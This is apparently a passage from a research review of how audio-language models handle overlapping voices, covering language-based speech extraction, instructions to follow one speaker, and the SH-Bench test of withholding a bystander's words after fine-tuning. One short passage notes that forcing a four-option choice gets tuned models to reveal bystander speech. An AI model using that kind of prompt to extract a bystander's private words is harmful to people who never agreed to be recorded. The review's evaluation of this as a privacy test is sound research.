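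A fairer test of selection by language takes both languages from one corpus. Yıldırım, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Language Information for Target Language Extraction*, built English–German mixtures entirely from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings. The training set had 9,945 English and 4,203 German speakers, enough that both languages should include good and bad microphones. They trained one network to extract the English voice and another to extract the German one.

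The score compares the network's output, ŝ, with the clean target, s:

SI-SNR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αs‖² / ‖αs − ŝ‖² ), with α = ŝᵀs / ‖s‖².

The factor α rescales the target so that a change in volume doesn't count as an error. On the test set, the networks scored 11.2 dB for both English and German, so the part of the output matching the target had about 13 times the power of everything else. The English and German volunteers' equipment could still differ on average, but the explanation can no longer be that one corpus is clean and the other noisy.

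Neither of those networks had to follow an instruction, since each knew only one job. Yıldırım, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Oriented Semantic Modeling for Target Language Extraction*, replaced them with a single network and a label that names the wanted language. The network also receives "semantic tokens", a prediction of the target's speech that a separate language model makes from the mixture. They then fed it contradictory inputs:

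| Language label | Semantic tokens | Match with the intended target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 12.0 dB |
| Correct | None | 10.9 dB |
| None | Correct | 9.1 dB |
| Correct | From the other voice | 2.6 dB |
| The other language | Correct | −20.1 dB |

At −20 dB, the part of the output that matches the intended target has about a hundredth of the power of the rest, so the network evidently extracted the other voice. Changing the label therefore switches which voice the network extracts, and a network can follow an instruction about language almost completely if it was trained with such instructions.

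The fourth row is more interesting for MUSA because the wrong content ruined the extraction even though the label was right. The label and the tokens had always agreed in training, so the network had no practice with conflicts between them, and a comparison with audio-language models can only be loose. But with those models too, an instruction specifies one voice while plausible content from another competes with it.

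Separation research also gives little support to the idea that mixed-language audio is especially hard to pull apart. Shim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *MOUSSE*, trained a system on English and Korean mixtures of two to four speakers. It improved the voices by 14.8 dB when everyone spoke English, 10.8 dB when everyone spoke Korean, and 13.9 dB when the languages were mixed. They take the lower score for mixed speech as a sign that crossing languages adds difficulty. But 13.9 is above the midpoint of the other two scores, 12.8, so the figures fit at least as well with the opposite view. (The English and Korean came from different corpora here as well.)

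### Naming a language in the prompt

An audio-language model has no dedicated language setting. A language can be named in the prompt, but this can have a different effect from such a setting. *Are you speaking my languages?* (Kim, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with recordings of one voice at a time. In that paper, "distractor" means a wrong language named in the prompt, not competing speech.

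With a prompt to transcribe one-word English clips "in" English, 1.7% of transcripts contained characters not used in English. When the prompt named a wrong language instead, the figure rose to 22.5%. Softening the prompt to say that the clip might contain the named language, among others, lowered it to 2.0%.

So the model partly treated the name of a language as an instruction about which language to write in. With two voices, this makes a request for "the English speaker's answer" ambiguous. The user wants what the English speaker said, but the model could instead translate the Spanish speaker's answer into English. A multiple-choice test with English options would not distinguish this error from any other confusion between the speakers. Free-form answers might, if the model sometimes left a Spanish word untranslated.

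### Newer models

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated MUSA or published results on it for models released since May. It is still a preprint by a single author, who plans to release the data and code when it is published. Until then, others will have difficulty checking how the distractors were made plausible, or whether a few easily confused items account for many of the errors.

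Tests without a competing language suggest that newer models still confuse one speaker with another. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual-MsASR*, asked recent models to transcribe videos in six languages and label every speaker. Overall speaker confusion rose from 9.1% with two speakers to 25.6% with seven or more. Gemini 3.7 Flash's error rate, counting both transcription mistakes and words credited to the wrong speaker, rose from 39% to 111% (added words can push it past 100%). They left out variety shows with too much overlapping speech, so these recordings were easier than MUSA's mixtures in that respect.

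In Ge and colleagues' comparison of languages, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an error rate of 23% on the Spanish videos and 246% on the Thai ones, and every other model also did worst on Thai. They attribute the gap to the Thai speakers' voices, which people who listened to the videos found more alike. Differences in voices could also distort a ranking of MUSA's distractors by language, such as Spanish against Korean, unless the same voices speak both.

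## When told to follow one speaker, do models disregard the other?

Models told to follow one speaker can usually still answer most questions about the other. Kankanala and colleagues told six models to focus on only the man or only the woman in a recording, then asked about both. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio correctly answered 85.8% of the questions about the voice it was told to follow and 84.8% of those about the other voice. People given the same instruction did much worse on the voice they were supposed to ignore, particularly in their native language.

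The speakers in each mixture all use the same language, either Indian English, Hindi or Kannada (a language of southern India), so the results don't show whether a distractor in another language is easier to ignore.

Kankanala and colleagues conclude that large models take in simultaneous voices better than people can but lack people's selectivity. Both conclusions follow less directly than they seem to, mainly because of how the questions work.

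### Two stories at once

Ten native speakers of Hindi and ten of Kannada each read ten stories in English and ten in their own language. Each story lasts about three minutes and has ten factual questions with four options each. Kankanala and colleagues made each mixture by adding a man's recording to a woman's at an average SNR of 0 dB.

The prompt contained an instruction to "focus only on" the male or the female speaker, followed by 20 questions in random order, ten about each story. For every question, the model had to pick a lettered answer and quote a line of the recording as evidence, with no option to decline.

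Forty people did the same task over headphones, with the same mixture in both ears. Half were native Hindi speakers and half were native Kannada speakers, and all spoke English as a second language. They heard mixtures in English and in their own language, and nobody heard the same speaker or story twice.

The table gives accuracy on the attended voice, then on the unattended one. The gap is the first minus the second, in percentage points.

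| Listener | English | Gap | Hindi | Gap | Kannada | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.5 / 60.4 | 12.1 | 91.0 / 59.0 | 32.0 | 80.8 / 45.0 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 / 82.3 | 5.5 | 97.0 / 82.5 | 14.5 | 88.5 / 82.0 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3 / 76.5 | 4.8 | 82.5 / 75.5 | 7.0 | 78.5 / 76.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74.3 / 77.8 | −3.5 | 80.5 / 77.5 | 3.0 | 68.0 / 65.5 | 2.5 |
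| GPT-4o Audio | 85.8 / 84.8 | 1.0 | 83.5 / 82.0 | 1.5 | 73.0 / 70.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 77.3 / 76.5 | 0.8 | 75.5 / 72.0 | 3.5 | 56.0 / 50.5 | 5.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 71.5 / 73.5 | −2.0 | 34.5 / 31.5 | 3.0 | 22.0 / 20.5 | 1.5 |

The gap averages about 27 points for people and 3 for the models, and most of the models' gaps could be due to chance. The increments in the models' scores are consistent with 400 questions per voice in English and 200 in each of the other languages. If every question were an independent trial, a gap would have to exceed 5 or 6 points in English, and 6 to 10 in Hindi or Kannada, to be distinguishable from sampling error. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds these thresholds, comfortably in Hindi and barely in English, and the true thresholds are higher because questions about the same story aren't independent. Still, 16 of the 18 gaps are positive, so the instruction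 probably has a small effect on most models.

### What the gap measures

A four-option question gives credit for lucky guesses. If listeners who missed an answer choose at random, the share of answers they actually took in is

h = (score − 25) / 75.

By this formula, Kannada listeners took in 74% of the answers from the voice they followed and 27% from the other. In English, GPT-4o Audio took in 81% from the voice it was told to follow and 80% from the other. These figures are probably a bit high because some wrong options may be easy to rule out without the audio, and Kankanala and colleagues don't report how models score on the questions alone. Audio Flamingo 3 scored below the 25% chance level in Kannada, which suggests that a small model could infer little from the options, though a larger one might infer more.

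The gap compares how much a listener took in from each voice, but it doesn't show whether the listener knew who said what. Two models could pick up every word of both stories even if only one of them could match the words to the speakers. If only the man's story has a boy who arrives late, a question about why the boy was late identifies the story by its content, so both models can answer it without using the voice. With questions like this, both would score 100% on each story and have a gap of zero.

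The test also gives models little opportunity to confuse one speaker's story with the other's. Kankanala and colleagues wrote the questions for each story separately, so the wrong options presumably don't come from the other story. Koo made the distractor plausible to avoid this problem.

The gap is meaningless when scores are very low. Audio Flamingo 3 has a gap of 1.5 points in Kannada because it extracted almost no information from either voice.

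### Do models hear more than people can?

The claim of superhuman listening rests mostly on results for the unattended voice, where the Gemini and GPT models outperformed people in all three languages. But the people were trying to ignore that voice. A fair comparison would need people who were trying to follow both voices, and the study had no such group.

A rough estimate suggests that the models might still outperform people. If people could trade accuracy on one voice for accuracy on the other, point for point, Hindi listeners would score 75% on each, compared with about 83% for GPT-4o Audio.

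That advantage could come from memory as much as from hearing. A model receives the recording and the questions together and can use any part of the audio while it answers, whereas a person presumably has to remember two three-minute stories. Native listeners remembered a single story well, scoring 95.0% in Hindi and 96.7% in Kannada, but two overlapping stories contain twice as much to remember.

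Another problem with the English comparison is that English was a second language for every listener. All five closed models beat people on the attended voice in English, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro beat native listeners in Hindi and Kannada.

People tend to do better than models on tests with less to remember. *MSI-Bench* includes English questions about background speech. When the background was 8 dB louder than the foreground, three hired listeners recovered the overheard fact 98.5% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in that experiment and newer than any that Kankanala and colleagues tested. When the background was 8 dB quieter, people and Gemini both recovered it only about 15% of the time. Three listeners is a very small sample, but a difference of 36 points is large.

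Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, compared 26 audio-language models with people on 32 tasks. Six models beat people overall, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the lead, but people beat every model in auditory processing, the group of tasks that depends most on fine detail in the sound. On the task with overlapping speech sounds, people scored 54.2% and the best model 38.9%. (The human scores rest on only 20 items per task.)

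Together, these results suggest that large models are very good at extracting and retaining the content of two long stories, but not that they are better than people at separating sounds.

### Is selectivity missing?

In a single prompt, Kankanala and colleagues instruct the model to focus only on one speaker, such as the man, then ask ten questions about the woman and require an answer to each. Because these instructions conflict, answering the questions correctly is a reasonable way to cooperate. A model that does so has clearly processed the woman's speech, but this doesn't show that her words would affect its answers about the man.

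Nor does it show that the model would repeat her words if it were allowed to decline, which is what Zhan and colleagues test.

Kankanala and colleagues may already have better evidence than the scores. Every answer came with a quoted line from the recording, which would show which voice the model drew on, but the team left the quotes for later work. Running the same mixtures without the instruction to focus would also help. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14.5-point gap in Hindi then disappeared, the instruction must have caused it.

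People also take in more of an ignored voice than they can report. In *Auditory Attention Decoding without Spatial Information* (2026), researchers recorded brain signals from people who heard the same mixture of two voices in both ears and followed one of them. A classifier correctly judged whether a stretch of the attended voice matched the brain signals 84.4% of the time, and a second classifier did nearly as well with the unattended voice, at 83.3% (chance was 50%). The match concerns acoustic features and their timing, so it doesn't show that people understood the ignored words. But it does show that a system can register both voices and still select between them later, so registering both is weak evidence that a model lacks selectivity.

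For somebody who only wants the woman's answer, the drop in accuracy on her speech when other people start talking is a more useful measure. The next table gives accuracy on the target voice alone, with one competing voice, and with two. Human listeners did not hear the three-voice mixtures.

| Listener | English | Hindi | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.3 → 72.5 | 95.0 → 91.0 | 96.7 → 80.8 |
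| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.8 → 87.8 → 79.5 | 100.0 → 97.0 → 89.5 | 99.0 → 88.5 → 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.0 → 81.3 → 63.3 | 100.0 → 82.5 → 81.0 | 98.5 → 78.5 → 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 91.5 → 74.3 → 69.8 | 94.0 → 80.5 → 72.0 | 89.0 → 68.0 → 58.5 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 95.3 → 85.8 → 72.8 | 96.0 → 83.5 → 71.0 | 95.5 → 73.0 → 53.5 |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 88.8 → 77.3 → 47.8 | 91.0 → 75.5 → 50.5 | 84.5 → 56.0 → 28.0 |
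| Audio Flamingo 3 | 92.0 → 71.5 → 62.8 | 69.0 → 34.5 → 22.5 | 50.0 → 22.0 → 21.5 |

One competing voice lowered Hindi listeners' scores by 4 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3 and GPT-4o Audio's by 12.5. By this measure, most of the models handled the distractor worse than people did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro handled it at least as well. The measure has its own weakness, since scores can drop because the competing voice masks the target speech as well as because the listener or model fails to select the right speaker.

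Two competitors, each as loud as the target, lower the SNR to about −3 dB. They also make the instruction ambiguous, because at least two of any three speakers share a sex, so "the male speaker" may describe two people. The models' gaps ranged from −4.2 to 10.0 points and averaged about 2. The largest was GPT-4o Audio's in Kannada, at 53.5% against 43.5%. Kankanala and colleagues describe the three-voice results as superhuman too, but there are no human scores to compare them with.

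### Can a model act on "the male speaker"?

Small gaps could also arise because a model hears both voices but can't tell which one the instruction refers to. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*, tested this ability in four open models, none of which Kankanala and colleagues used. In each recording, a man and a woman ask different questions in English, with a 1.5-second pause between them, and the model has to answer only one speaker's question, such as the woman's. The content of the questions gives no clue to which one the user wants answered.

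On the recordings with maths questions, Qwen2.5-Omni named the speaker's sex correctly 95.4% of the time but picked the right utterance only 76.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It got 82.4% of the maths questions right when it answered both, and 47.7% when it had to choose one. MiniCPM-o picked the right utterance 94.8% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 88.7% when it answered both questions to 93.3% when it had to choose. An open model can therefore follow an instruction to select a speaker by sex, but identifying the speakers' sex correctly doesn't guarantee that it will. The models that Das steered similarly had the requested speaker's words available internally but didn't select them.

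*HEAR Who Said What* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for two of the six models that Kankanala and colleagues tested. It tested 20 models on real recordings of meetings, conversations and broadcasts, with no deliberate mixing of languages. Given a line from the recording and five voices to choose from, GPT-4o Audio picked the right voice 60.3% of the time. Given a voice and five lines, it picked the right line 43.5% of the time. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 11.7% and 21.6% on the same two tasks, no better than the 20% expected from guessing.

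The recordings, with about four speakers each, are quite different from the three-minute stories. Even so, GPT-4o Audio resembles the hypothetical model that processes both stories but cannot reliably tell who told which. If that is right, its small gap comes more from difficulty matching speech to speakers than from difficulty with attention, and a firmer instruction to focus would probably not help much.

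### Why a native language helps people

People scored higher on the target in their native language, but they also understood a single voice better, by 14 points in Hindi and 15 in Kannada. Much of the advantage therefore comes from ordinary comprehension. Kankanala and colleagues argue for better selective attention based on the gap, which was 32 points in Hindi, 36 in Kannada and 12 in English.

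The evidence is stronger for Hindi than for Kannada. With a second voice playing, Hindi listeners lost 4 points on the target in their own language, while the two groups together lost 9 points in English. Kannada listeners lost 16 points in their own language, more than the combined loss in English. The gap between their scores on the target and the ignored story is wide because they understood so little of the ignored story, not because they followed the target especially well.

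People scored 60.4% on the ignored English voice, as much as on the ignored Hindi voice and 15 points more than on the Kannada one. One plausible explanation is that people can predict the next word more easily in a language they grew up with, which helps them follow one voice. Prediction also let Cherry's listeners keep following a message. In a second language, people may lose track more often, start listening to the other speaker and pick up some of that story. But the stories differed between languages, and the English readers were also speaking a second language, so other explanations are possible.

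### Models know some languages better than others

With a single speaker, the large models' unequal training across languages was barely visible in their scores. GPT-4o Audio scored between 95% and 96% in all three languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did better in Hindi and Kannada than in English, which Kankanala and colleagues attribute to the Indian accents in the English stories.

Adding a second voice hurt both models more in Kannada than in English. GPT-4o Audio lost 22.5 points in Kannada and 9.5 in English, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 10.5 and 3. Overlap removes part of the signal, and a model that is weaker in the language is probably worse at inferring the missing part.

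Transcription results support the same conclusion. In *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on phone recordings of psychiatric interviews and got word error rates of 14% in Indian English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. The Kannada figure may overstate the difficulty, because Kannada puts a lot of meaning into long words and one wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error.

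Audio Flamingo 3 struggled in Hindi and Kannada even with one speaker, and *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) also found it consistently weak in Hindi and five other Indian languages. Later models are still uneven. *PolySpeech-100* (2026), which covers more than 100 languages and dialects, found that Gemini 3 Flash did far better than GPT-Audio-mini and the open models on languages with little training data.

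So if the target speaks English, a Kannada distractor's words should rarely mislead Audio Flamingo 3 but could mislead Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kankanala and colleagues' recordings would test this well because the same 20 people read stories in English and in their own language. Mixing an English story with a Kannada one would change the distractor's language without changing the pool of voices.

### Newer models

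Kankanala and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Lee and colleagues' benchmark allows an indirect comparison: Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.8% across the benchmark's tasks, GPT-4o Audio 48.5% and Audio Flamingo 3 22.0%, so the best newer models are much better at working out who said what.

Part of that score comes from the wording, though. Lee and colleagues replaced one line in each conversation with the same words spoken in a synthetic copy of another participant's voice, which changed the right answer but not the transcript. On questions about which lines came from the same person, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.2% right with the original recordings but answered both the original and altered versions correctly only 47.6% of the time. For GPT-4o Audio, the figures were 80.0% and 15.7%.

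## Can a model keep back what a bystander said?

After fine-tuning, some models can keep back what a bystander said. Zhan and colleagues' SH-Bench test gives a model audio of a main speaker and a bystander, then asks questions about both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without special training, declined 59% of the questions about the bystander when told to listen only to the main speaker. Two small open models declined 94% and 96% after fine-tuning. All the speech is in English, so the results don't cover bystanders who speak another language.

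### The person who never agreed

Unlike the phone's user, a bystander did not choose the phone or accept its terms, cannot switch it off, and may not know that it is listening. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) treats revealing information about background speakers as a separate privacy risk from exposing the user.

New products make his situation more common. The Apple Watch Series 12 can show its wearer the last 15 seconds of speech as text (Shivam, 2026, *AI wearables can listen and watch*). The watch processes the speech on the device, and only when the wearer presses a button, but these controls protect the wearer more than the person across the table.

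The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, raises the same concern in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026). Some glasses have microphones that can record background conversations the wearer isn't part of. EU data protection law exempts a wearer who uses the glasses for purely personal purposes, but not the company that supplies the AI. If that company decides why and how to process the recording, it can't rely on the wearer to inform the people nearby.

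### What SH-Bench asks

The test set has 200 recordings, half of them real. For the real half, GPT-4o wrote scripts set in a coffee shop, a gym, a shared living area, public transport or a waiting room. The main speaker talks at length to an AI device, while the bystander makes a few short remarks, often including private details about health or travel. Pairs of people hired online then recorded the scripts on their own phones and laptops.

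The synthetic half comes from AMI, a collection of English meetings in which each participant wore a headset microphone. Zhan and colleagues took stretches of two to three minutes in which one person did most of the talking. They mixed 20 to 50 seconds of another person's speech, 10 dB quieter, into each stretch at a random point and added the echo of a meeting room.

Each recording has ten questions, five about each person. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option that is some version of "I don't know". The questions don't name a speaker. One asks which session number somebody logged, so a model has to work out who mentioned a session number before it can protect the bystander.

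The questions about the two people also avoid contradicting each other, so SH-Bench, unlike Koo's benchmark, measures disclosure and mostly leaves source confusion aside.

The model answers every question twice, once in general mode and once in selective mode. Only selective mode limits it to what the main speaker said, so "I don't know" becomes the correct answer to questions about the bystander. The selective prompt also describes the main speaker and gives the privacy of anyone in the background as the reason for the limit.

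The selective prompt does not instruct the model to decline such questions. It ends with a request for the letter of the correct choice, so the model has to infer that ignoring a person means not answering questions about them. Some of the leaks may come from a model following that final request literally.

### One score from four accuracies

The two speakers and two modes give four accuracies. Zhan and colleagues combine them into a score called Selective Efficacy (SE), which is their harmonic mean:

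SE = 4 / (1/G_main + 1/S_main + 1/G_by + 1/S_by)

G stands for general mode, S for selective mode, and "by" for the bystander. For Gemini 2.5 Pro,

SE = 4 / (1/97.3 + 1/97.0 + 1/65.5 + 1/59.2) = 75.8.

The ordinary average of those four numbers is 79.8. A harmonic mean gives more weight to low values, so a model can't make up for leaking the bystander's words by doing well on the main speaker.

A model also can't score well by declining every question. Llama-Omni 2 picked "I don't know" for 87.0% of the bystander questions in selective mode, much more often than Gemini. But its accuracy on the main speaker fell from 95.7% in general mode to 32.9% in selective mode, too low to be useful to the person it is supposed to serve. In general mode, it also answered only 15.3% of the bystander questions correctly, less than the 20% expected from random picks. Its SE is 34.0, much lower than its ordinary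 average of 57.7.

Here are the full results, in percent. The pipeline separates the voices, transcribes them and gives the text to GPT-4o.

| System | Main, general | Main, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 96.7 | 97.2 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 65.9 |
| Llama-Omni 2 14B | 95.7 | 32.9 | 15.3 | 87.0 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 96.0 | 95.5 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 63.9 |
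| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 96.2 | 95.6 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 69.0 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94.2 | 93.7 | 54.7 | 31.5 | 56.1 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 96.9 | 96.3 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 97.0 | 65.5 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 72.3 | 84.4 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 56.1 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, fine-tuned | 97.4 | 94.3 | 81.0 | 96.1 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 93.8 | 90.2 |

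Each accuracy is based on 1,000 questions, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way for mid-range accuracies. The real margin is somewhat wider because groups of five questions share a recording.

### Discretion or poor hearing?

Selective accuracy alone can't separate obedience from poor hearing, but the two modes together allow a rough check. In general mode, Gemini missed 34.5% of the bystander questions. Suppose it answered "I don't know" to every one of those. In selective mode it gave that answer to 59.2%, so the change of prompt must have increased its share of "I don't know" answers by at least

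S_by − (100 − G_by) = 59.2 − 34.5 = 24.7 points.

The same calculation gives at least 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 2.3 for Llama-Omni 2. It gives zero or less for the pipeline and the other four models without fine-tuning, so their results are consistent with the instruction having no effect.

Zhan and colleagues plot the two bystander accuracies against each other and find that the models without fine-tuning lie roughly along a falling diagonal, which they interpret as a trade-off between comprehension and privacy. But a model that ignored the instruction and said "I don't know" whenever it missed the answer would fall on the same line. The sum of the two accuracies gives only a minimum for the instruction's effect, because models also choose wrong answers in general mode. Counting the "I don't know" answers in general mode would show how large the effect was.

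Gemini's results on the two halves of the test set support the same conclusion. It declined 68.2% of the bystander questions on the real recordings and 50.2% on the synthetic ones. In general mode, it answered only 54.4% correctly on the real recordings, against 76.6% on the synthetic ones. The minimum effect of the prompt is similar in both, at 22.6 and 26.8 points. Gemini probably declined more on the real recordings because it made out less of the speech, and a version that made out more but followed the prompt no better would leak more.

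### How much does the description help?

The description in the selective prompt is based on what the main speaker says near the start. Zhan and colleagues also ran the test without this description, telling the models only that the main speaker was in the foreground. Gemini's accuracy on bystander questions fell from 59.2% to 45.6%, and its SE fell from 75.8 to 69.0. Kimi-Audio's bystander accuracy fell from 31.4% to 22.0%, while Qwen2.5-Omni 7B lost about 5 points and Step-Audio-2-mini about 3. Accuracy on questions about the main speaker barely changed for any of them.

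So the description mainly helps a model recognise what to withhold, possibly through the topic rather than the voice. Given that the main speaker is recording a gardening podcast, the model can guess that a question about a blood test concerns somebody else.

A woman asking her phone about an appointment is unlikely to summarize her conversation first, so 45.6% is probably the better estimate of Gemini's performance in everyday use, at least with a bystander this quiet.

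### Training a model to decline

Zhan and colleagues call their remedy bystander privacy fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. They made 3,768 new mixtures from the AMI meetings, in the same way as the synthetic test recordings but with different speakers.
2. They wrote 20 questions for each mixture, about 75,000 in total, half about the main speaker and half about the bystander. Some were multiple-choice and some open-ended.
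3. They gave each question two instructions. One asks the model to answer, and the other tells it to refuse if the question is about the bystander.
4. They trained the language model on these examples and left the audio encoder and every other part unchanged.

The paired instructions use the same recording and question about the bystander. The model should answer under one instruction and refuse under the other, so it can't succeed by always refusing or never refusing. Its answers to questions about the main speaker should be the same under both, so it also has to learn which speaker said what.

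The training used LoRA, a method that keeps each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, here of rank 32. If W were a square matrix with 4,000 rows, it would hold 16 million weights, while B and A together would hold 256,000. Training therefore takes far fewer resources.

SE rose from 56.1 to 91.7 for Step-Audio-2-mini and from 63.9 to 90.2 for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. By the check above, the selective prompt raised their rate of "I don't know" answers by at least 77 and 76 points, so both models respond to it. They barely depend on the description of the main speaker, since removing it lowered their accuracy on bystander questions in selective mode by only 1 to 2 points.

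In the abstract of their July 2026 paper, Zhan and colleagues claim a 47-point gain in bystander accuracy over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their results table shows 96.1% against Gemini's 59.2%, a gain of 37 points. The 47-point figure matches the gap to the pipeline.

The models were trained only on synthetic mixtures, and some of the benefit did not carry over to real recordings. After training, both models declined more than 99% of questions about the bystander on the synthetic test recordings. On the real ones, Qwen declined 90.0% and Step-Audio 92.8%, up from 53.0% and 35.8% before training. Step-Audio also answered slightly fewer questions about the main speaker on the real recordings, 91.6% in selective mode compared with 97.2% in general mode, possibly because it sometimes mistook the main speaker's words for the bystander's.

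Training made both models better at hearing the bystander, too. In general mode, Step-Audio's accuracy on bystander questions rose from 54.7% to 81.0%, and Qwen's from 48.2% to 82.0%. The encoder was frozen, so the extra answers must have come from information that already reached the language model. (Das's experiment with attention heads led to a similar conclusion about speakers who take turns.)

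The tuned model protects the man in the kitchen much better than the original did when it is given the right instruction, but reveals more about him than the original when it isn't. He can't control which instruction the model gets.

### When "I don't know" isn't an option

Next, Zhan and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option, so the models had to pick one of four answers. In selective mode, a model that did not use the bystander's words to choose would be right about 25% of the time. The table gives accuracy on bystander questions.

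| Model | General | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 63.1% | 61.5% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, fine-tuned | 82.4% | 55.4% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, fine-tuned | 82.7% | 28.0% |

The instruction made almost no difference to the original models. After fine-tuning, Step-Audio scored close to chance, but Qwen did not. With the same correction for lucky guesses as for Kankanala and colleagues' scores, Qwen still revealed about 41% of the bystander's answers and Step-Audio about 4%. Yet Qwen had declined 93.8% of these questions when refusal was an option. It had learned to choose that option much better than it had learned to keep the bystander's speech out of its answers.

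Even Step-Audio doesn't behave like a model that heard nothing, which should give all four options about the same probability. Zhan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Step-Audio's average entropy was at most half the maximum, so it usually favoured some options over others, but its accuracy was rarely better than chance.

A forced choice is an artificial test, because a real assistant can nearly always decline to answer. With open-ended questions, the tuned models refused 92% and 96% of questions about the bystander, up from 45% and 48%, and at most 1% of questions about the main speaker. Still, a user who wants to know what the bystander said can easily write "pick one of these four", so a forced choice is a plausible attack.

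### Is withholding the same as not listening?

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes concealing an answer from erasing it. If a different prompt can bring the answer back without any change to the weights, the model was concealing it. The general prompt brings back more than 80% of the answers, so by this standard the fine-tuned models conceal what the bystander said, as they were designed to, rather than erasing it.

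In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the text model Qwen2.5-7B two-option questions and told it to hide the correct option. The model never gave the answer, but a simple linear classifier could read it from the model's internal state every time. Nobody seems to have tested this with a bystander's speech. The result may not carry over exactly, because a model has to work out an answer in order to hide it, but could in principle disregard a voice without processing what was said. With a frozen encoder, however, the bystander's words reach the language model regardless of the prompt.

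How much this difference matters depends on what we want to protect him from. If we're worried that the woman, or somebody who borrows her phone, will learn about his clinic appointment, a reliable refusal is most of what he needs. People do much the same when they overhear people at the next table in a restaurant and don't repeat what was said.

Refusing to repeat a bystander's words does little to address concerns about the recording itself. EU law covers capturing and storing information about an identifiable person as well as disclosing it, so a company may still have processed a bystander's data even if its model heard him and disclosed nothing. In its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), the EDPB advised designers to consider filtering technology so that only the user's voice is recorded. One such system, described in Siddiqui's *VoxLock* (2026), removes other voices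 before transcription and reportedly let through only 9 background words in 85 minutes of background speech.

SH-Bench would give that approach a low score. If a filter removed the bystander before the audio reached the model, a model that didn't guess would answer "I don't know" in both modes. Its general accuracy on the bystander and its SE would both be close to zero, even though it had nothing to leak. SE rewards a model that can hear the bystander and keep back what was said. That is a sensible goal for a device that sometimes needs other voices, such as smart glasses that warn a blind wearer of hazards and shouldn't filter out a stranger shouting "Stop!" But SE is the wrong measure of privacy for a phone that only ever serves one person.

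A model that refuses to repeat a bystander's words can still reveal what it infers from their voice. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested what audio-language models infer from people's voices. The models identified gender with up to 92.89% accuracy, and most almost never refused questions about physical traits. SH-Bench contains only direct questions about what the bystander said, so it doesn't test these inferences or show whether a model would mention the man's appointment in a summary of the whole recording.

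### If the bystander speaks another language

Nobody seems to have run a test like SH-Bench with a main speaker in one language and a bystander in another. Koo's benchmark mixes languages but doesn't test whether a model will reveal the distractor's words on request.

If the man speaks Spanish, the model may understand him less well, which would protect him by accident. The refusal rule it learned may also fail to apply to Spanish, which would expose him. The second possibility is more worrying for a language the model knows well.

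The nearest evidence about speech comes from *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which one person tells the model a secret and asks it to keep it, and then somebody asks about it. The speakers take turns, and each dialogue is in either English or Chinese. Kimi-Audio kept the secret 73% of the time in English and 38% in Chinese. Qwen2.5-Omni kept it 41% and 32% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in Chinese (84%) than in English (81%). Wang and colleagues attribute the lower Chinese scores to poorer speech recognition in Chinese and language models trained mostly on English. After they trained Kimi-Audio on both languages, it kept the secret 88% of the time in English and 79% in Chinese.

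That training included Chinese, so it doesn't show whether English training alone would have been enough. Studies of unlearning, which means training a model to forget particular information, have tested this for text, with differing results. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that forgetting mostly stayed in the language of training, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting often spread in part to other languages, and that training in several at once worked better. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers 174 combinations of language and script, found that the supposedly forgotten material could still be accessed in many languages.

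Bystander privacy fine-tuning might transfer better than this, because it teaches a rule about whose speech to disclose instead of deleting facts one by one, and such a rule needn't depend on the language. But the model may have learned a narrower rule. In every training mixture, the bystander spoke English, was 10 dB quieter than the main speaker, and talked for less than a minute. "Decline questions about the quiet voice" would have worked just as well in training as "decline questions about the bystander". If the bystander stands closer to the phone than the main speaker does, the narrower rule would protect the main speaker instead. A rule that treated any foreign language as background would also fail on glasses that translate for their wearer, where the foreign voice is often the one to follow.

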